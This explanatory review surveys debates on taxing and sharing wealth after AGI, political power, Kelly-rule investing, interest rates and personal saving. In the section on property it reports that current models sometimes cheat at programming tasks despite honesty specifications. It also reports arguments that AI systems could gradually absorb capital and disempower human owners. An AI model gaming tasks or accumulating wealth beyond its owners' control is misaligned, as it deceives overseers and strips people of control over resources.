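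Whether Trammell's reply succeeds depends on why inequality is bad. A consumption tax deals with it at lower cost if the problem is that some people live far better than others. The tax does much less if the problem is power, because an owner can control companies without spending anything on personal consumption. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026), an American law review article, also argues that these taxes don't adequately address inequality, because people value wealth itself as well as what it buys.

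A consumption tax would also raise little if AI systems used most resources for their own purposes. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax those systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year.

Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid both slower growth and capital flight, since landlords can't move their land abroad. But these taxes can't raise more than the resources earn. If resources receive about 5% of all income, even taxing all of that away and paying it out equally would lower a Gini coefficient of 0.95 only to about 0.90. The tax could still prevent poverty, because 5% of an economy ten times the present size is half of today's national income. Mowshowitz favours it for that reason, though he agrees that it wouldn't solve inequality. The limit might also rise. Urban land already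 earns a good deal more than 5%, and Trammell and Patel expect resources eventually to receive nearly all income if solar panels and robot factories fill the planet, though perhaps not for a long time.

### Inheritances, spending rules and pooled savings

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so they should mind this tax less than one on their own spending or wealth. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich may not die in this future. He adds that taxing people mainly at death would distort their behaviour far more than a regular wealth tax would. Trammell and Patel cannot easily dismiss the first objection, because they mention people who never die as one reason fortunes might last.

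They also suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth, as foundations must, but the share would have to be high. In the earlier example, the owner of the faster-growing fortune already spends 4% of it a year, so a 5% minimum would slow its growth only from 16% to 15%. Slowing it to the other fortune's 7.5% would take a 12.5% minimum. Mowshowitz asks what would count as spending, and expects enormous waste as owners used up resources just to comply. Trammell and Patel concede in a footnote that some people would choose "spending" that was really investment, such as research.

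Two milder proposals would help small savers earn the same returns as large ones. Governments could let banks invest deposits more freely, perhaps with stronger deposit insurance. Governments could also make it easier for firms to go public, or harder for them to stay private. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* goes furthest in this direction. As Trammell and Patel describe it, leading AI projects would merge into a few publicly traded companies, which governments would regulate like utilities. Such measures would narrow the gap in returns but wouldn't help people who have nothing to invest.

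### Who should control the capital?

How a government raises money is a separate question from how it shares it out. It could, for example, tax consumption and use the revenue to buy shares for everyone. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, leave taxation aside and rank the main ways of sharing by how much control they give citizens over capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work.)

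| Scheme | What people receive | How they control the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They don't |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | By electing the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | Through the state, which votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | By voting as shareholders themselves |
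| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own equipment, with a device to stop or destroy it | Directly |

People who receive cash can spend it as they choose, including on capital. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might still hand out capital: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone else, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

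Imas told Patel that he worries about a basic income because people would depend on whoever was in office. He sees a different weakness in basic capital because someone has to choose the shares. Patel gave the example of a portfolio full of Anthropic shares in a world where an unknown robotics company ends up with the profits. Shares also don't always bring much control. Musk kept about 82% of the votes in SpaceX after its listing, according to Barchart.

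### Could voters still impose the tax?

All these schemes need a government that still answers to its citizens. A common theory is that democracy spread because industrial economies depended on workers, who could organise and strike. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* concludes that AI capable of replacing labour would weaken society's incentive to care about people and make existing powers harder to dislodge.

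Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they are able to disrupt an economy, even one that doesn't need their work. AI may, for instance, let many more people make biological weapons. They don't want anyone to be able to devastate the world, but they think a society could deliberately keep enough disruptive power in enough hands to give everyone a say. They compare this to people going to the gym once they stopped doing physical work, but don't explain what the political equivalent of the gym would be.

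Trammell and Ho add that rich countries already make large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, which shows that such transfers can last for a long time. But most voters who support these transfers still work and expect to grow old themselves.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, responded to the argument about disruption in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. He wrote that biological weapons kill people, so they threaten a state less as machines take over its work. If the threat did work, a large free population would endanger the state, giving it a reason to reduce the population or control it more tightly. He also argued that several other sources of popular power would fade along with labour's share of income. States now rely on human officials, soldiers and police, and they face the risk of revolt. AI could replace the officials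 and soldiers, and predictive policing could detect dissent before it spread. Kulveit did not rule out violence in the short term.

Kill switches on machines would address his point that biological weapons endanger people more than states, but not his other point, because a government that feared its citizens would have every reason to remove the switches. Citizens would also have to get the switches installed while they still had the power to insist on it. Mowshowitz expects that once people without capital lose their leverage, anything they receive will be charity, although the economy would be so rich that it would cost the owners very little.

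## Should people save or invest differently because of it?

Trammell and Patel end their discussion of inequality with investment advice for people who want a noticeable share of future wealth for themselves, their heirs or the causes they support. Someone who just wants to live well can ignore it. They recommend accumulating capital early, joining or founding private firms with valuable AI technology, and taking unusual risks. For investments that are hard to resell, they recommend capital that can move abroad, in case a shock or a tax hits the country it is in. They say anyone who reaches the top should save almost everything and make it hard for themselves and their heirs to do otherwise.

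A footnote in the essay weakens the case for investing in AI firms in particular. Most of the profit from past technologies went to the owners of whatever the technology made more useful. Railways, for example, did less for their owners than for people with goods to trade. The developers of new technologies still tended to do better than the average firm. The advice would also be pointless if governments capped inequality, in which case Trammell and Patel think the future could belong to whoever has the most children.

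### How much to bet

The amount of risk matters as much as the choice of firm. An investor who follows the Kelly rule stakes whatever fraction of her wealth maximises its expected logarithm. Suppose that a bet pays even money and she wins it 60% of the time. If she stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so over many bets her wealth typically changes per bet by a factor of

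(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

This is largest when f is 20%. Staking half her wealth each time gives a higher expected return, but her wealth will usually shrink.

| | Stake 20% | Stake 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return per bet | 4% | 10% |
| Typical growth per bet | 2.0% | −3.3% |
| Typical result of 100 bets, starting with $1 | $7.49 | $0.03 |
| Chance of ending with less than $1 | 18% | 76% |
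| Chance of ending with over $1,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The expected return on the larger stake comes from a few extremely lucky gamblers. Trammell and Patel conclude that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly criterion will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

But the rule doesn't help anyone catch up. If two people make the same bets in the same proportions and one starts a thousand times richer, she stays a thousand times richer. So Trammell and Patel tell people who are behind to take more risk than the rule calls for, while warning that "you will probably go bust". In the example, staking half makes a thousandfold gain five times as likely, but more than half of those who try it lose over 90% of their money.

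The example gives investors a good bet, whereas real investors don't know their odds. Going bust would also be worse than it is now, because people may be able to earn little afterwards. The strategy suits people who care enormously about being near the top and have something else to live on.

### Would today's owners still own anything?

Mowshowitz agrees that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises, but he objects to the premises, including several he considers unstated: the world still supports human life, people still hold most of the capital, they invest sensibly even though AI systems can outthink them, and everyone respects property claims however large they become. He also thinks that AI systems will find it hard to do business if they can't own property, but that if they can, they will be the best investors and will end up with everything.

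Owners have often lost their property to someone stronger, as the Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

Property could still survive if AI systems end up obedient roughly as their developers now intend. Companies train models to follow written specifications, which tell them to serve users and obey the law. An executive who wanted to replace those instructions with loyalty to himself would have to get the change past his own safety staff, the shareholders and the government. Rich people would run much of the transition, and they would want money to keep its value. This account is reasonable, but it depends on the training working. Current models still sometimes cheat at programming tasks, although their specifications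 tell them to be honest.

Even a peaceful and lawful transition might not protect human owners. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares them with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats became minor players within one or two centuries, even though they had controlled politics and owned most of the capital when industry needed huge investments. Factories earned far more than farmland, and their founders often began with a small loan and reinvested the profits. Landowners understood farming but couldn't tell what a factory would earn on a given site, so they couldn't charge a rent that captured most of its value.

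Millidge expects AI systems to gain on people in the same way, by keeping and reinvesting whatever value their human owners fail to capture. Even if only 1% goes to AI systems in each round of growth, he argues, the human share will shrink geometrically. At that rate it would halve in 69 rounds. But he thinks established owners today probably keep less than half of new value. If half went to AI systems each time, the human share would fall below 1% in seven rounds.

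The argument therefore depends on how much wealth leaks from human owners to AI systems. History is a poor guide to that, because the newcomers who displaced the aristocrats were people, whereas AI systems can accumulate wealth only if the law lets them own it or nobody enforces the law. Millidge himself sees little commercial reason to build AI agents that work for themselves, though he fears that companies will gradually give them more autonomy.

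In his comment under the essay, Kulveit used Millidge's argument against Trammell and Patel. He expects the human share of capital to go to roughly zero, because AI systems will know more than the people investing in them. He added that economists treat preferences as fixed although culture shapes them, and that people who keep their property could still come to want different things. Elsewhere, in a remark that Mowshowitz reprints, he mocked two levels of "cope". People at the first level believe that their labour will always be valuable, while those at the second see that this is naive but believe the same of their AI shares.

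Some saving still makes sense despite these objections. Millidge thinks that people who invest their capital well will probably see high returns even as their share of the total collapses, and that almost everyone might live far better than today. If he is right, ordinary savers who only want to be comfortable could do well, but the advice won't work for its intended audience, people who want a share of the total.

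### The "permanent underclass"

People also disagree about whether a shrinking share matters. Thompson asks in Stratechery why anyone should mind not owning the robots if robots meet every material desire. He accepts that people judge their lives by comparison, and thinks social media has made this worse by showing everyone the lives of the very rich. He would therefore welcome the rich leaving for other galaxies, where nobody could see them. He says he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art, but he is also working hard to build up capital for her.

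Mowshowitz would gladly live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and ageing and death had ended. By his account, Patel replied that critics had misunderstood him and that inequality itself is the problem. Even if everyone had a real income of $10 million a year, Patel would find it hard to justify the heirs of Larry Page, a founder of Google, owning galaxies because of early investments. Mowshowitz rejects this, but agrees that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. One of his readers argues that property rights depend on most people having a stake in the existing order, so extreme inequality could destroy the rights that would protect Mowshowitz's larger fortune.

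In Silicon Valley, the worry became a slogan that people have only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". In his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander traces it to articles by Rudolf Laine, by the blogger Philosophy Bear, and by Trammell and Patel.

Laine wrote *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* a year before Trammell and Patel's essay. He observes that it is hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and founded his rocket company, Blue Origin, two years before SpaceX began. Blue Origin was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX has dominated it. An AI that matches a star researcher, by contrast, can be copied for anyone who can pay to run it. Money will then buy results more easily, he argues, and people without it will lose the chance to rise through exceptional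 work. In Laine's best case, the world resembles a much richer, more unequal and completely static Norway. In a worse one, a "permanent aristocracy" rules a "future underclass" that accepts its place, as most people did under feudalism.

Laine later added a note saying that his main concern was society's weaker incentive to care about people at all, though many readers had thought it was inequality between people. Philosophy Bear suggests that the owners of capital have reason to worry too, in an essay on what capitalists should do once capital no longer depends on them.

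Alexander had replied to Laine in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* and conceded that a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the universe "may feel weird and bad". By January 2026 he was more impatient. He thinks well-off people in technology spread the slogan, while the poor have more immediate problems. He expects most futures with very powerful AI to end in annihilation or plenty, with only a "tiny shoreline" between them ending in rule by a few owners. Even there, he joked, the worst case is owning a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. If these are the last years in which individuals can affect history, Alexander would rather people used them for something other than business software.

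Many readers objected to the moon example, so he restated the argument in plainer terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in shares today becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could live as well as they do now if private charity and governments redistributed 1% of all wealth, since 1% of an economy 100 times larger would equal today's whole economy. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He therefore concluded that whether someone has a few hundred thousand dollars or tens of millions before the transition would affect little except their pride.

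The first calculation assumes that a small shareholder keeps pace with the economy. If new private firms or AI systems capture most of the growth, $25,000 will become much less than $2.5 million. The second calculation is more robust because it requires so little. Laine similarly estimated that if American billionaires spent 1% of their wealth on foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. But both calculations depend on someone choosing to give the money away, and Laine's main fear is that those in power will have less reason to do so.

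Alexander also concedes that people in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. This could affect a very large number of people and outlast their savings.

### Saving for very different futures

Economists usually expect people to save less, not more, if they think AI will transform the economy. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains the reasoning. If people expect to be much richer later, an extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is now. If they expect to be dead, it will be worth nothing. In either case they want to spend now, and interest rates must rise before anyone will lend. A standard approximation is

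interest rate = impatience + γ × growth rate + yearly chance of catastrophe

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1% and γ of 2, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 5%. Growth of 20% gives 41%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, the rate is 15%.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this relationship to study what financial markets expect. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues argued that because real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, markets either expected transformative AI to be a long way off or were badly wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing.

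Higher interest rates can also push share prices down while dividends rise, as Trammell and Patel mention in passing. Suppose a share will pay $3 next year, its dividend grows by 2% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The share is worth $3 ÷ (5% − 2%) = $100. Now suppose AI doubles the next dividend to $6 and raises its growth to 20%, and the interest rate rises to 41%. The share is then worth $6 ÷ (41% − 20%), or about $29. An owner who can wait ten years will receive dividends of $37 a year, but one who has to sell straight away loses 71% of her money. If γ were 1 instead of 2, the price would double along with the dividend.

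Fear of catastrophe, by contrast, would make productive assets cheap and things people can enjoy immediately expensive, according to an appendix on asset prices in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).

All this applies to people who expect to share in average growth. Someone who expects to lose her wages has a strong reason to save. Suppose that the value to her of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her spending, and that she assigns these made-up probabilities to four futures.

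| Future | Chance | Spending compared with today | Value of an extra dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | 30% | the same | 1 | 0.30 |
| Broad abundance | 50% | 10 times | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Wages collapse, no redistribution | 10% | one fifth | 5 | 0.50 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | none | 0 | 0 |

Before any return on her investments, a saved dollar is worth 0.85 to her, and more than half of that comes from a future she gives only a 10% chance. If she moved that 10% to broad abundance, the total would fall to 0.36. People who disagree about how much to save may therefore mostly be disagreeing about whether governments or the rich would support people who had lost their wages.

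Competition for wealth could be another reason to save. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy where each household's share of automated labour depends on its wealth when AI arrives. Households accept lower returns from productive capital because owning more of it gives them a larger share of that labour later. In the model, one-year interest rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The result depends on the assumption that AI goes to whoever is already rich, which also underlies the slogan about the underclass.

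Slow change might be harder on some workers than a sudden shock. In his conversation with Patel, Imas described American telephone operators, whose work was automated over about 20 years from 1920. They found other jobs, but at lower pay. Imas thinks governments respond quickly when unemployment jumps by two or three percentage points, as they did during Covid, but may do little when people drift into worse work. Trammell thinks it unlikely that AI would replace very many workers without also making the economy much richer. If he is wrong, people would need money they could reach at once and that didn't depend on share prices. A pension that pays nothing until her sixties would do little for someone who lost her career at 45.

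### Pay, shares and purpose

Alexander thinks savings are worth having for the transition, but he rejects the idea that only AI companies' employees will prosper. Their advantage is mainly company shares, and outsiders can buy shares in Google, or hold parts of OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly through Microsoft and Amazon. An outsider with 75% of his wealth in Google is in the same position as an employee with 75% of hers there, and Alexander recommends that neither do so. AI shares may partly insure a worker against being replaced by AI, since they could gain value when her wages fall. They are worse insurance for someone who works in the industry, because she could lose her job and her savings in the same crash. For someone who regulates AI companies or judges their safety, owning them would also be a conflict of interest.

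In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine accepts that his argument makes personal finance matter more over the next two to ten years. But he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of it. He would be "slightly sad" if someone gave up an ambitious project on AI to build up capital at Anthropic, though he couldn't blame them much. He thinks this may be the last period in which individual ambition can change the world, and that using it to earn a salary would waste it.

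Readers have drawn other conclusions. A 31-year-old wrote under Laine's essay that he had left an investment fund to train as a physician assistant because he expected health care jobs to last longer than most. He now thought giving up his $250,000 salary had been a mistake.

People who want to influence the future, and not just live comfortably in it, can compare saving with giving. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of it. Suppose careful investment and bargaining could turn that share of wealth into 20 billionths of all influence over the future. Suppose also that another $10 billion spent on AI safety now would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. A donation of $1 million would then cut the risk by one in a million, which is 50 times the share of influence the same money could buy later. If extra spending on safety were a hundred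 times less effective than that, saving would be the better choice.
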